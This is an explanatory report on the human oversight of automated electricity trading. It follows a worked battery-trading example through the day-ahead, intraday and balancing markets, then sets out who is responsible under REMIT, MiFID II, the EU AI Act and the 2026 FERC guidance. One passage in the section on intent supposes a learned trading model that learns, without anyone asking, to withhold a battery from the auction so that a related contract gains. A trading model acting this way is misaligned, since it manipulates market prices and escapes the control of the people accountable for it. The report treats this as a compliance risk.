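# Human oversight of automated electricity trading: opacity, loss of control and what oversight requires

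## Automated electricity trading and the people around it

Automated electricity trading, or algorithmic trading, is the buying and selling of electricity with software that sets at least one feature of an order, such as its price, quantity or timing. EU law defines it similarly. A person may still choose the strategy and set the limits. In many cases, though, the trader only watches how the algorithm performs, according to *Algorithmic Trading in Wholesale Energy Markets* (2024), a study by the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), which regulates energy and competition. ACER (2026), the EU agency that coordinates the national energy regulators, says such trading often runs "at speeds and volumes beyond human capacity". This speed and volume make it useful but also hard to supervise.

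### Why supply must match demand

An electricity grid stores almost no energy, so generators and batteries must at every moment feed in as much electricity as people draw from it. The frequency of the alternating current falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds consumption. Kok, Wilbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration of digital platforms and artificial intelligence in the Dutch electricity system*, describe this matching as a process on a scale of a few seconds and warn that without it, frequency problems eventually lead to power failure.

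The system operator (TenneT in the Netherlands) keeps that balance in real time, which would be very difficult if every producer and supplier chose whatever quantity suited them. Markets prevent most of the imbalance beforehand by giving each company a financial reason to match its sales and purchases to what its plants will produce and its customers will consume. The operator then corrects the rest.

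Wind and solar power make the remainder larger. ACM notes that even a small cloud can significantly affect solar output. Forecasts improve as delivery approaches, so companies keep adjusting their positions until the last moment. ACM counts 168 separate intraday products for a single Dutch delivery day: 24 hourly, 48 half-hourly and 96 quarter-hourly. A new weather forecast can change the right price for dozens of them at once, too many for a shift of traders to reprice by hand.

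### One delivery hour, from auction to settlement

The battery in this example has a power of 100 MW, the fastest rate at which it can charge or discharge, and a capacity of 200 MWh, the amount of energy it can hold. When full, it can discharge at full power for two hours. Its owner is an investment fund with no trading desk, so the fund pays an optimiser, a trading company that decides when the battery charges and discharges. The optimiser runs software from an outside provider, so three companies are involved in every order before it reaches a market. The example covers 18:00 to 19:00 on a winter weekday, uses invented prices and ignores charging losses.

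The main market for that hour is the day-ahead auction, held the day before, in which participants send their orders to a power exchange such as EPEX SPOT or Nord Pool. *Functional Architecture of European Electricity Trading Markets* (Kurz and Stricker, 2026) explains that one joint calculation combines the exchanges' order books with the capacity of the lines between price zones and determines which orders clear. Pricing is marginal, so in the simple case every accepted seller in a zone receives the price of the most expensive offer that the auction needs. The optimiser's software has offered 100 MWh for the hour at €100 per MWh or more. The auction clears at €120 per MWh, which brings in €12,000. The software has also sold the battery's other 100 MWh for the following hour, so the battery has nothing left to sell that evening.

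Treating the hour as a single block is also a simplification. An ACER decision of September 2024 opened the day-ahead auction to 15-minute products, according to *Market Report 2025* (2025) from ENTSO-E, the association of European system operators. The sale can thus consist of four blocks of 25 MWh, each with its own price.

Intraday trading starts once the day-ahead results are out. Most of it is continuous, meaning that orders stand in an order book and a trade happens whenever a buyer's price meets a seller's. Europe added intraday auctions in 2024, but ACER's *Share of volume traded in auctions and in continuous trading* (2025) puts the continuous share for the rest of that year at 96% in Austria and 95% in Belgium. During the afternoon, the forecast for 18:00 shows more wind and the price for that hour drops to €90, while the price for 20:00 to 21:00 climbs to €130. The software buys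 back 40 MWh of the earlier sale for €3,600 and sells the same 40 MWh for the later hour at €5,200, making €1,600 before the battery has delivered any of this electricity.

The day-ahead auction is still the larger market, but the intraday market is growing. EPEX SPOT's *Monthly Power Trading Results September 2025* (2025) report 52.4 TWh of day-ahead trading and 20.6 TWh of intraday trading. Day-ahead volume was about 3% lower than in September 2024, while intraday volume was about 14% higher.

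Shortly before delivery, trading closes and the system operator takes over. It pays power stations, batteries and flexible consumers to raise or lower their output or demand at short notice, which is called balancing. At 18:30 a fault develops in the battery's power electronics. The optimiser's position for the hour is now 60 MWh, but the battery delivers only 50, so the operator has to find 10 MWh elsewhere.

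Australia and much of the United States divide the work differently. There, the system operator's software decides how much each plant produces, typically every five minutes, a decision called the dispatch. A battery owner submits a bid stack, which is a set of quantities with a price for each, and the operator's software picks the cheapest combination that the network can carry. Many owners use an autobidder, software usually supplied by an outside provider, to calculate and submit their bids. A single autobidder may serve many competing plants, which affects the whole market.

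In the last stage, after delivery, the system operator compares what each participant traded with what the meters recorded, and charges or pays for the difference, called the imbalance, at a separate price. The company that bears this cost is the balance-responsible party, which may be the owner or a firm under contract. If the imbalance price is €300, the missing 10 MWh cost €3,000. Earnings for the hour are then €12,000 minus €3,600 minus €3,000, or €5,400, with another €5,200 due from the later hour. Several decisions led to that result, and quite possibly no person made any of them on the day.

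A company that supplies households makes similar calculations about the electricity it has to buy. In a design proposal for trading systems, Kurz and Stricker define the open position as forecast demand minus the company's own controllable generation, its forward contracts, its day-ahead and intraday purchases, and any balancing energy. A supplier that expects its customers to use 500 MWh in the hour, and has 200 MWh from its own plants, 150 MWh from forward contracts and 120 MWh from the auction, is still short by 30 MWh. It can buy the 30 MWh intraday or pay for it as imbalance. Customers don't see any of this directly, only a tariff and perhaps an app that decides when the car charges.

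### Three kinds of software that people call "the algorithm"

Trading algorithms belong to market participants. They serve one company's interest, and their contents are usually a trade secret.

Market-clearing and dispatch algorithms belong to exchanges and system operators. They take all participants' orders and find the outcome that fits the market's rules and the network's limits. The calculation can be far too large for anyone to follow by hand, but the rules are the same for all participants and are open to inspection. The €120 came from the orders, many of which other companies' trading algorithms had written, and was not programmed into the auction.

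The remaining kind works on the customer's side of the meter. Retail pricing software sets tariffs, and device-control software decides when a car charges or a heat pump runs. Kok and colleagues found in 2022 that digital platforms of this sort were active mainly in reserve markets, where the system operator buys balancing capacity, and that companies were pursuing electric-car charging most actively. An aggregator is a company that pools many small devices so that it can sell their combined capacity. Ten thousand cars that each draw 10 kW add up to 100 MW, the same power as the battery, and an aggregator that delays their charging can sell the reduction in much the same markets.

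A single product may do more than one of these jobs. Kok and colleagues list Tesla's Autobidder among the platforms that control electricity supply, and it also trades electricity for large batteries in wholesale markets. The distinction between jobs still matters when something goes wrong, because it determines whom to ask. The fund can ask the optimiser why the 40 MWh moved to a later hour, and the exchange can explain an odd clearing price. A driver who finds their car uncharged in the morning has to ask a supplier or an aggregator, and may not know which.

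### Inside a trading algorithm

ACM sorts trading software into three types by how much of the decision the software makes. ACM devised this distinction for its study. The examples apply it to the battery's afternoon.

| Type | What the software does | What a person still decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal generator | Predicts prices, demand or volatility, or recommends a strategy | Whether to act on the signal | Gives a 70% chance that 20:00 will be dearer than 18:00 |
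| Execution algorithm | Places and adjusts orders to carry out a decision from outside the algorithm | Whether to trade, how much, and within which price limits | Buys back 40 MWh in small pieces at no more than €92 |
| Trading algorithm | Decides whether to trade, then places the orders | The strategy, the limits, and whether the algorithm keeps running | Detects the price gap, buys back the 40 MWh and resells them for 20:00 |

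A company creates a trading algorithm by connecting a signal generator directly to an execution algorithm. This removes the step at which a trader would have looked at the signal and might have decided not to act on it.

Trading software also differs in how it reaches its output. In the simplest case, a programmer writes the whole rule, such as "offer 10 MWh if the price is at least €100". In a more complex case, the programmer fixes the form of the rule and the software keeps recalculating the €100 threshold as new information comes in. In the most complex case, a learned model finds the rule itself. Developers usually train it on past data, from which it learns how much profit each choice yields in a given situation, which inputs matter and how much weight each should get. Signal generators and trading algorithms can have hundreds of inputs, including weather data, grid data and price histories.

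Anyone who reads code can check the €100 rule. With the recalculated version, they can at least look up the value in force at 15:07. A learned model may contain no line that states the rule. Kok and colleagues observe that such a model is also harder to test in different scenarios than an algorithm that people designed for a specific goal.

Autonomy and complexity do not necessarily increase together. A trading algorithm with full control over its orders may consist of a page of written rules, while an elaborate neural network may only show a forecast to a trader. In ACM's survey, companies used or developed machine learning mainly for signals, although in power, unlike gas, they also applied it to trading algorithms. In July 2024, ACM's press release on the study, *use of algorithmic trading on the energy market has increased strongly*, reported that most algorithms were still rule-based,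 with parameters that traders set themselves, and that self-learning algorithms were arriving slowly.

### How much of the trading is automated

ACM's study is the most detailed public account of who uses which automated trading tools, but it draws on few people. The regulator held twelve interviews with energy companies and traders, trading platforms and a provider of surveillance technology. It then sent a voluntary survey to companies selected by their trading volume on the Dutch spot markets, leaving out those that averaged less than one trade a day. About 20% replied. ACM analysed no trading data, examined no algorithms in depth and did not check whether companies follow the procedures they described. The findings therefore depend on what traders said about themselves, and those who answered about power trade more, on average, than all the companies that received the survey.

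Twelve respondents said they use or develop algorithms for power trading. About nine of the twelve reported each of the three types. The twelve include only companies with algorithms, so this three-quarters share does not apply to all power traders. Of 15 respondents, eight build all their software themselves, six combine their own with purchased algorithms, and one relies entirely on a third party. An owner who hires an optimiser, like the fund with the battery, is further removed from the software than any of these respondents.

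Interviewees said that transactions on the intraday power market used to be typically 100 MWh in size and have now declined to as little as 0.01 MWh. This compares a typical old trade with an extreme new one, so it doesn't show that the average has shrunk ten-thousandfold. The decline still matters for oversight because it multiplies the number of trades. Selling the battery's 100 MWh was once a single decision that a trader could remember afterwards, but selling it in slices of 0.1 MWh takes a thousand trades.

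Market-wide figures also indicate extensive automation, though they measure different things. ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026), a bulletin on the EU regulation against manipulation of wholesale energy markets, cites published analyses of EPEX SPOT in which automated systems accounted for 44% of traded volume in 2020 and 70% in 2024. S&P Global Commodity Insights' *Power markets boost algorithmic trading amid changing sector dynamics* (2023) reported that 83% of orders and 59% of volume on the exchange's continuous markets came through programming interfaces in 2022. In the same article, the head of the trading-software company PowerBot cautioned that orders sent through such interfaces are not necessarily automated. Allowing for this, and for exchanges with much less automation, he estimated that algorithms could be executing around half of continuous intraday volume across Europe. He has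 a commercial interest in algorithmic trading, but his estimate is lower than the exchange's 2022 figures.

ACER also reports that daily transactions in wholesale energy products, including gas, rose from one million in 2015 to over 30 million in 2025. These figures understate trading activity because most orders never become trades. The number of order events (submissions, amendments and cancellations) per completed trade has been rising on the continuous intraday power markets since 2016.

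Only 671 of the 21,169 companies on the EU's register of energy market participants, or about 3%, have declared that they trade with algorithms. ACER seems to suspect under-reporting. It contrasts the low figure with the extensive use that its surveillance analysts observe, and reminds companies that they are obliged to notify. In theory, both could be right if a few hundred firms did most of the trading. A better count should follow after 29 October 2027, when ACER starts to receive an identification code for the algorithm behind each reported transaction.

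Evidence about language-model agents, which use the kind of model behind chatbots to plan and act, is much thinner, and the published work mostly concerns neighbouring tasks. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (Jonah, 2026) tests an agent that schedules household appliances using live half-hourly prices, weather forecasts and estimates of solar output. The agent controls devices and sends no orders to a wholesale market. *Large Language Model-based power dispatch agent* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues) proposes a framework for power dispatch rather than trading. The consultancy BCG expects most of the value of AI in power trading to come from prediction, optimisation, automation and risk analytics, and sees more opportunity for agents in gas and liquid fuels. Firms have strong reasons to keep profitable methods secret, so the lack of published cases is weak evidence that no one uses these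 agents to place live orders.

### Opacity, agency and oversight

The next morning, the fund's asset manager sees that the battery delivered 50 MWh in an hour for which 100 MWh had been sold at auction. The fault accounts for 10 MWh of the shortfall, and she asks the optimiser about the other 40.

If the optimiser can only reply that the model chose the later hour, she has run into opacity, which means that a person responsible for a decision, or affected by it, cannot find out the reason for it. A complete record does not solve this. Some of ACM's interviewees argued that algorithms improve transparency because they document every trading decision accurately, while others thought that machine learning could obscure the rationale. Both can be true of one system, since the log shows that the software bought back 40 MWh at 15:07 but not why it did so.

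Agency is her practical ability to understand, choose and change what happens to the fund's plant and money. Suppose the optimiser explains the trade, but she would rather keep more energy in reserve on winter evenings. If the contract gives her no say in the settings, she understands the decision but cannot change the next one. A household can have or lack the same kind of agency over its car battery and its bill.

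Human oversight means having people with enough knowledge, time and authority to correct or stop an automated system. At 15:07, only somebody at the optimiser could have done this. A junior trader on shift may have had the time to intervene but not the authority, and the developer who knew the model best may have been on a break.

Firms differ a good deal in how they oversee their trading algorithms. For a check reported in December 2025, ACM had access to the documents of companies that trade gas and electricity. All of them said they use pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks on an order before it reaches the market. According to ACM's *energy traders reduce risks of algorithmic trading, but additional improvements are needed*, most had given the approval or oversight of algorithms to an independent role. At others, the division of duties was less clear, and procedures for developing,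 testing, approving and monitoring algorithms were limited. To show why the division matters, ACM gives the example that a trader should not be able to raise a limit "just like that".

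## Assigning responsibility and establishing what the law requires

When someone questions the 15:07 order, the fund, the optimiser and the software provider can each say that another is responsible. The fund never saw the order, the optimiser didn't write the software, and the provider doesn't trade. Unless they have agreed beforehand who answers for what, an asset manager who asks about the order may be sent from one to the next.

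### Who answers for the order

The Regulation on Wholesale Energy Market Integrity and Transparency (REMIT) is the EU's main rulebook against market abuse in electricity and gas. Its duties fall on the market participant, meaning any person who enters into transactions in a wholesale energy market, including by issuing orders. The optimiser is the market participant for the 15:07 order because it trades in its own name. The fund may also be a market participant, for instance if it sells its electricity to the optimiser under a wholesale contract, but it still isn't the trader of this order.

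A firm that buys its trading software has the same legal obligations as one that writes its own. ACER's *Open letter on the notifications of algorithmic trading and direct electronic access* (2024) counts vendors' stand-alone algorithms as algorithmic trading, however simple they are, and gives PowerBot as an example. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national financial supervisors, takes the same view for financial markets. According to its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), an investment firm that uses a third party's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for compliance.

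Other arrangements change who has which duties. An exchange member can let another company send orders under the member's trading code, which EU law calls direct electronic access. If the fund ran its own trading software and sent orders under the optimiser's trading code, the optimiser would have to report that it provides this access, and the fund would have to report its algorithmic trading. In ACER's view, renting software as an online service is not direct electronic access, because no second company is trading.

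ESMA also considers chains in which one company's algorithm generates an order and another company executes it. The executing company then counts as an algorithmic trader, even though it didn't decide to trade. This applies to financial instruments, but it is a sensible guide for spot electricity, where the published guidance is thinner. For the battery, the possibilities look like this:

| Arrangement | Who has the trading duties | What the fund should find out |
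|---|---|---|
| The optimiser trades in its own name with rented software | The optimiser | What the optimiser can see and stop without the provider |
| The fund trades in its own name with rented software | The fund | Whether it employs anyone able to supervise the software |
| The fund's software sends orders under the optimiser's code | The fund for its trading, the optimiser for the access it provides | Whose limits apply to each order |
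| One company's software generates orders and another company executes them | The executing company, and the other one too if the same rules cover it | Which company keeps which records |

The table identifies the responsible company, but the company still has to name who approves each version of the software, who sets its limits, and who on shift can stop it. The financial rules require clear lines of accountability and a separation between trading desks and supporting functions. The separation prevents the problem in ACM's example, where a trader can raise a limit alone.

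The company that is accountable to the regulator can be different from the one that bears the financial loss. ESMA says that companies can divide the operational work but cannot transfer regulatory accountability. They can also agree who covers a loss. The software provider might promise to compensate the optimiser for a faulty update, but the regulator would still pursue the optimiser over the orders that the update produced. If the battery fails to deliver and this causes an imbalance, the balance-responsible party is charged for it, whoever was at fault.

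### Records and rights to put in the contract

A company can only take responsibility for software that it can examine and stop. ESMA says an outsourcing contract should give the trading firm continuing access to the algorithm's functioning and performance, including its data, test documents and records. The firm should also be able to monitor, suspend or end the trading "without dependence on the third-party provider's consent or intervention".

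To reconstruct the 15:07 trade, the optimiser would need at least:

- the version of the software that was running, including any learned model, and the test results for that version
- the forecasts and prices that the software had received by 15:07
- the limits and settings in force, and the name of the person who last changed them
- every order, amendment and cancellation, with its time
- any warning that appeared, and what the person on shift did about it.

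EU law does not require this exact list for spot electricity. But without these items, the optimiser can't tell a bad forecast from a wrong setting or a faulty update, and each needs a different repair.

The optimiser also needs a technical way to exercise its right to suspend. If the only stop button is on the provider's website, the optimiser depends on the provider in practice, whatever its contractual rights. The contract should therefore specify a way to cancel orders that works when the provider's system is down. It should also specify who manages the remaining positions, because electricity already sold from the battery is still owed.

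Providers understandably object that their model is a trade secret. ESMA's wording leaves room for a compromise, since it covers data, tests and records but doesn't expressly require the source code. ESMA also accepts that a firm may lack direct control over a third party's system. The firm can then rely on a contractual commitment that the system meets the legal requirements, but it remains ultimately responsible. Such a commitment is weaker than access, which might let the optimiser notice a problem before it causes a failure rather than only sue afterwards.

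ESMA wants the firm to take an active part in setting the pre-trade controls, rather than leave them entirely to the provider, so that they reflect the risk the firm wants to take. Even a firm that outsources its whole risk-management function needs a designated internal function that contributes to those settings. A small optimiser that outsources its trading should therefore still help decide how much trading is too much.

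None of these rights belong to the fund, because ESMA is concerned with the firm that trades, and the fund is that firm's customer. If the asset manager wants to keep more energy in reserve on winter evenings, the fund's contract with the optimiser needs to give her the right to change that setting. She would also want an explanation of unusual trades within a fixed time, notice before a new model takes over, and a right to suspend trading on her battery. The optimiser may reasonably ask for compensation if she suspends trading, particularly if it shares in the revenue, and it is better to negotiate the amount beforehand.

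### REMIT Article 5a

Article 5a of REMIT, added in the regulation's 2024 revision, is the binding EU rule for algorithmic trading in electricity. REMIT's definition of algorithmic trading covers orders for wholesale energy products when an algorithm sets individual parameters with little or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to place the order, its price, quantity and timing, and how to manage it after submission. The definition excludes systems that only route orders, confirm them or process completed trades.

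In its letter, ACER treats a company's own algorithm as in scope, along with an execution algorithm supplied by an exchange if it adjusts orders automatically, for instance by dividing a large order into slices. A standard iceberg order, which shows the market only one predefined portion of its quantity at a time, is out of scope because the slices don't respond to market conditions. Signal generators are also out of scope because they don't act in the market themselves.

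The optimiser's intraday software is therefore in scope when it buys back 40 MWh in small pieces, even if a trader chose the quantity and the maximum price. A price forecast on a trader's screen is out of scope unless the company connects it directly to an execution algorithm.

Article 5a(1) requires effective systems and risk controls suited to the company's business. The trading systems must be resilient, have enough capacity, and operate within appropriate thresholds and limits. The controls must prevent erroneous orders and any behaviour that could contribute to a disorderly market, and must ensure compliance with REMIT and the exchange's rules. The company must also have arrangements for continuing its business if the systems fail, and must test and monitor the systems properly.

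These duties are broad. Article 5a(1) sets no maximum order size or required number of people on shift, and it doesn't use the term "human oversight". An optimiser with three batteries and a utility with thousands of customers can comply in different ways, which is reasonable but makes it harder for an outsider to judge compliance. Each company has to justify what it counts as proper monitoring, even for a system that sends an order every second.

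The notification requirement is more definite. Since 7 May 2024, market participants that engage in algorithmic trading have had to notify both ACER and the national energy regulator where they are registered. In most member states, a single declaration through ACER's registration tool covers both. Companies registered in Italy, Romania or Slovenia notify their national regulator, and ACER treats that as notice to itself too.

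Notifying the regulator about an algorithm does not by itself mean that the regulator has examined or approved it, and the notification gives the fund no evidence of the software's quality. The national regulator may also ask for a description of the trading strategies, the parameters and limits, the main compliance and risk controls, and details of testing. The company must keep records on these matters that are good enough for the regulator to check compliance. In practice, these records matter more than the notification because they must already exist when the regulator asks for them.

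REMIT is law, but ACER presents its letter as its own view of that law and calls the examples in it non-exhaustive. A company that departs from the examples doesn't automatically break REMIT, but it should be able to explain why its tool is different.

Regulators do pursue breaches of REMIT in general. The Italian news site Rinnovabili.it reports in *REMIT, 536 casi sotto esame nel terzo trimestre 2026* that ACER had 536 possible breaches under review in the third quarter of 2026, having recorded 121 new cases and closed 38 that quarter. Cases from the period included a €5 million fine against the Italian utility A2A for market manipulation and three episodes of erroneous orders. Alerts linked to algorithmic trading also increased. An alert only prompts an analyst to look, so the increase may reflect more automated trading, better detection or more misconduct.

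### Financial rules, and why a human click isn't enough

Electricity also trades as a financial product. A supplier can buy a future that fixes the price of next winter's electricity, and if the future is a financial instrument, the EU's financial-markets directive, MiFID II, applies. Article 17 covers algorithmic trading, and a binding technical standard, RTS 6, details its requirements. An ordinary intraday purchase for delivery this evening is a spot trade and doesn't fall under these rules.

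| | REMIT Article 5a | MiFID II Article 17 and RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Wholesale electricity and gas products, including spot trades | Financial instruments, including many electricity futures |
| Companies | Market participants that trade with algorithms | Investment firms, and some exempt companies that trade directly on financial venues |
| Controls | General duties suited to the business | Similar general duties, with detailed requirements for testing, limits and staff |
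| Notification | National energy regulator and ACER | Financial supervisors of the firm and of the trading venue |
| Regular review | No annual report in Article 5a | Annual self-assessment and validation report |

MiFID II can apply to energy companies that don't need authorisation as investment firms, although they sometimes assume it can't. Many are exempt because their dealing in commodity derivatives is ancillary to their main business. But ESMA points out that Article 17(1) to (6) still applies to certain exempt companies if they are members or participants of a regulated market or a multilateral trading facility, another type of trading venue. A utility may therefore have one algorithm for spot trades under REMIT and another for futures under both REMIT and MiFID II. It would be sensible to run both to the stricter standard, though the law doesn't require that for the spot algorithm.

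ESMA's briefing followed a joint review that national supervisors conducted in 2024 because of a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. They found that most investment firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that practices differed and were not always robust. The briefing is non-binding, and supervisors don't have to explain a decision not to follow it, but it shows an energy company what a financial supervisor is likely to ask.

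One of those questions is whether firms fall outside the definition if they make a trader approve orders before they go out. Some argue that they do, because MiFID II, like REMIT, refers to "limited or no human intervention". ESMA disagrees. It says human intervention takes trading outside the definition only if a person determines all the individual parameters of the order, so a trader's approval is not enough when the software has determined any of them.

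Suppose the optimiser's software proposes selling 40 MWh for 20:00 at €130 and a trader clicks "approve". The trade is algorithmic, because the software chose the price, the quantity and the hour. It would not be algorithmic if the software only reported a 70% chance that the price would be higher at 20:00 and the trader worked out the order herself. A trade is harder to classify when the software recommends 40 MWh at €130 and the trader types those figures into a separate system. She has formally determined every parameter, but she may have added no judgement of her own.

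ESMA's reading is convincing when a trader routinely clicks to approve orders. If it were wrong, a firm could escape the duties to test and limit its software by adding a button. A trader who approves several hundred orders per shift also can't examine them all. The approval may still be a useful safeguard, but it doesn't replace testing and limits.

It is less certain that energy regulators will treat a click the same way under REMIT. The two definitions are almost identical, and ACER cites ESMA's guidance when it explains why slicing an order counts as algorithmic trading. But ACER describes an algorithm as something that depends on human intervention only to a limited extent, if at all, and its letter contains no example of a trader approving finished orders. A company in this position would do better to notify, because a declaration takes little effort and a careful company would want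 the accompanying controls anyway.

RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and to stay in contact with colleagues who know the technical details. ESMA infers that AI systems should be explainable, and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. The optimiser's reply that "the model chose the later hour" would be unlikely to satisfy ESMA. This requirement is ESMA's interpretation, since neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. ESMA also wants supervisors to look at how firms account for AI in their annual self-assessment, and it lists retraining a model among the changes that may call for new tests.

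### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit legal description of human oversight, but that description probably doesn't apply to the optimiser's trading software. The Act is binding. It sorts AI systems by risk and applies most of its demanding duties only to the high-risk group. Some trading software isn't an AI system under the Act. A rule that people wrote out in full, such as "offer 10 MWh if the price is at least €100", normally falls outside the definition, while a learned model is likely to fall within it.

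For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. They must enable the people in charge to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough
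- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to rest in a safe state.

The company that uses the system, called the deployer, has its own duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Even if the provider complies by building a good stop control and explaining it, the deployer breaks the law if it assigns oversight to a trainee who is not allowed to use it.

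The high-risk list in Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity, which it treats as critical infrastructure. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A recital, which helps to interpret the Act but creates no duty, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect its physical integrity, or people and property, but that the infrastructure doesn't need to function. Software that detects a dangerous fault and disconnects equipment is an obvious candidate, while a demand forecast used only for buying electricity is not.

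ESMA states that AI-based algorithmic trading is currently outside the high-risk category and that the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review. The statement concerns financial trading and doesn't bind a court, but the same reasoning applies to spot electricity. Annex III has no entry for trading, and a bad trade by itself usually costs money without endangering anyone. ESMA also notes that transparency duties may apply if an AI system interacts directly with people, as a customer chatbot does.

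The fund's battery might use two models. The trading model decides to sell 40 MWh for 20:00 instead of 18:00, and the dispatch model turns the resulting commitments into instructions to charge or discharge at particular moments. The Act's test depends on what each model is meant to do and what its failure could cause. The fact that only dispatch moves electricity is therefore not enough to classify trading as low-risk and dispatch as high-risk.

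If the dispatch model makes a mistake, the battery may discharge an hour early and miss its delivery. As long as separate protection keeps the temperature, voltage and current within safe limits, the likely result is an imbalance charge. With that design, the dispatch model is probably not a safety component, so both models are classified the same way. The recital supports this, since it distinguishes protective systems from those the infrastructure needs for its normal operation.

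The answer changes if the dispatch model itself decides when cells are too hot and must disconnect, because it then has a safety function and a wrong decision could start a fire. If the battery also counts as part of the critical infrastructure that supplies electricity, the dispatch model is likely to be high-risk while the trading model is not. A single product that does both jobs would have to be assessed as a whole, even if the provider calls it a trading tool.

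A case between these two is less clear. Suppose thousands of batteries follow the same dispatch software, and a fault makes them all stop discharging at once. This may endanger the grid, though not the batteries themselves. The definition could cover this case because it refers to endangering people or property, but the recital's narrower description suggests otherwise. A company with such a system should get legal advice and document its reasoning. Keeping the physical protection separate is good engineering whatever the classification.

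These duties don't apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed it (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, including the electricity entry, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, such as certain machinery. REMIT Article 5a already applies, so an electricity trader has no reason to wait for the AI Act before assigning someone to supervise its algorithms.

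### Intent, and the American guidance of November 2026

Manipulation, unlike an erroneous order, raises the question of intent, which can be harder to establish for a learned model than for a trader. When a trader places false orders to move a price, investigators can look for evidence of that purpose in messages and phone calls. A learned model has an objective, such as maximising revenue, and may learn to achieve it through manipulation that nobody had in mind.

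In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) polices manipulation in the electricity and gas markets it regulates. Its anti-manipulation rule requires scienter, a culpable state of mind that includes recklessness as well as deliberate deceit. FERC's 2026 Report on Enforcement (Docket No. AD07-13-020), published on 19 November 2026, includes compliance guidance on AI in energy trading on pages 67 to 69. Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026), a law firm summary, describes this guidance as the agency's first public guidance on the subject.

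According to Baker Botts, FERC holds that market rules still apply when a company uses AI, and that relying on AI is neither a defence nor "a pathway around the scienter element". The company remains responsible even if the AI recommended or directed the trade. Baker Botts adds that individual traders may be responsible too. FERC considers how people train and monitor the AI "critical in determining the intent behind [AI]-driven trading".

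The optimiser might hold a large contract whose value rises with tomorrow's auction price, and its model might learn to withhold the battery from the auction because the contract gains more than the battery loses. If a manager asked for this, the intent is clear. If nobody did, an investigator could ask whether the optimiser had tested for such behaviour, whether an alert had appeared, and whether anyone had ignored it. Deliberately avoiding such checks may itself be evidence of recklessness.

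By contrast, part of REMIT's definition of completed manipulation depends largely on effect. It covers transactions and orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and those that secure an artificial price without a legitimate reason. Attempted manipulation, however, involves intention. A European company should therefore not expect a lack of intent to end an investigation, though it may affect the penalty.

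The American guidance recommends that companies regularly back-test AI-generated strategies by running them on past market data, then audit them to find the cause of any problem and confirm that it has been solved. It also recommends teaching traders and other staff that the rules still apply when AI is involved, and training models to recognise and avoid manipulation, possibly with trading data from past settlements and enforcement cases. This data only covers kinds of manipulation that investigators have already caught, so companies would still need audits.

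FERC also recommends keeping the prompts and instructions used to train AI models. Baker Botts notes that these may count as trade data under existing retention rules, such as the five-year period for companies with permission to sell at market-based rates. A prompt is a written instruction to a language model, and many trading models have none. The equivalent records for the battery's model would be its training data, the objective it was to maximise, the constraints on it and the changes people made afterwards. These records can protect or incriminate a company, depending on whether it told its model to stay within the rules.

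Transmission companies in the United States are not allowed to give preferential treatment to their affiliated trading businesses. If both use the same AI system, an employee on the grid side might enter confidential information about a line outage, and the system might then use it in an answer to a trader. This would be a breach even if nobody intended the disclosure.

The recommendations are advice, but the anti-manipulation rule, the market operators' tariffs and the retention periods are binding. Earlier editions of the enforcement report carry disclaimers. FERC's *2023 Report on Enforcement* (2023) states that its contents are not binding on the Commission, and FERC's *2025 Report on Enforcement* (2025) states that it is a staff product that doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's views. Even so, Baker Botts expects that ignoring the new guidance could count against a company in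 an investigation. The firm sells advice on this subject, but its expectation is plausible because a company that had read the recommendation to audit its model and chose not to would need a good explanation.

Baker Botts explains that FERC can't impose a contested manipulation penalty by itself. Unless the company settles, the case goes to a federal court, where the company can ask for a jury. The guidance describes what FERC's investigators will look for, but the courts have not yet worked out how a jury should infer intent from a model's training records.

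### Great Britain and the North American reliability rules

Great Britain kept its own version of REMIT after leaving the EU, and its energy regulator, Ofgem, enforces the ban on manipulation. The EU's 2024 revision has no automatic effect there, so Article 5a doesn't set the rules for a company that trades only in Great Britain. Companies that trade in both markets must comply with both versions.

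In May 2025, Ofgem published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector. It recommends clear accountability, risk assessment in proportion to the possible harm, and staff who are competent to oversee the systems. The guidance is good practice and adds no new legal duties. Licence conditions, consumer law, data protection law and the British REMIT rules still bind companies whichever software they use, so a supplier can't excuse a breach of its licence because an algorithm made the decision.

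The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, which become mandatory in the United States once FERC approves them. It doesn't police trading strategies. Its 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time system operations is advisory. The mandatory standards apply to the companies that own and operate the equipment, whether or not they use AI. For example, the standards require certified staff in key control-room roles, and a company can't meet that requirement by installing a model.

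If the fund's battery were in the United States and large enough for these standards to cover it, its operator would have to follow the transmission operator's operating instructions unless doing so were physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. A more profitable plan from the autobidder would not justify refusing, so the battery's operator would need a way to override the software.

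## Finding out what the system decides and why

When the optimiser says that "the model chose the later hour", there may be one or more underlying problems, each needing a different remedy. The optimiser may not understand its own model, or it may depend on a provider that keeps the method secret. The trade may also have resulted from a forecast that the asset manager never saw, or from prices that many other bidders produced together.

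### Where the opacity comes from

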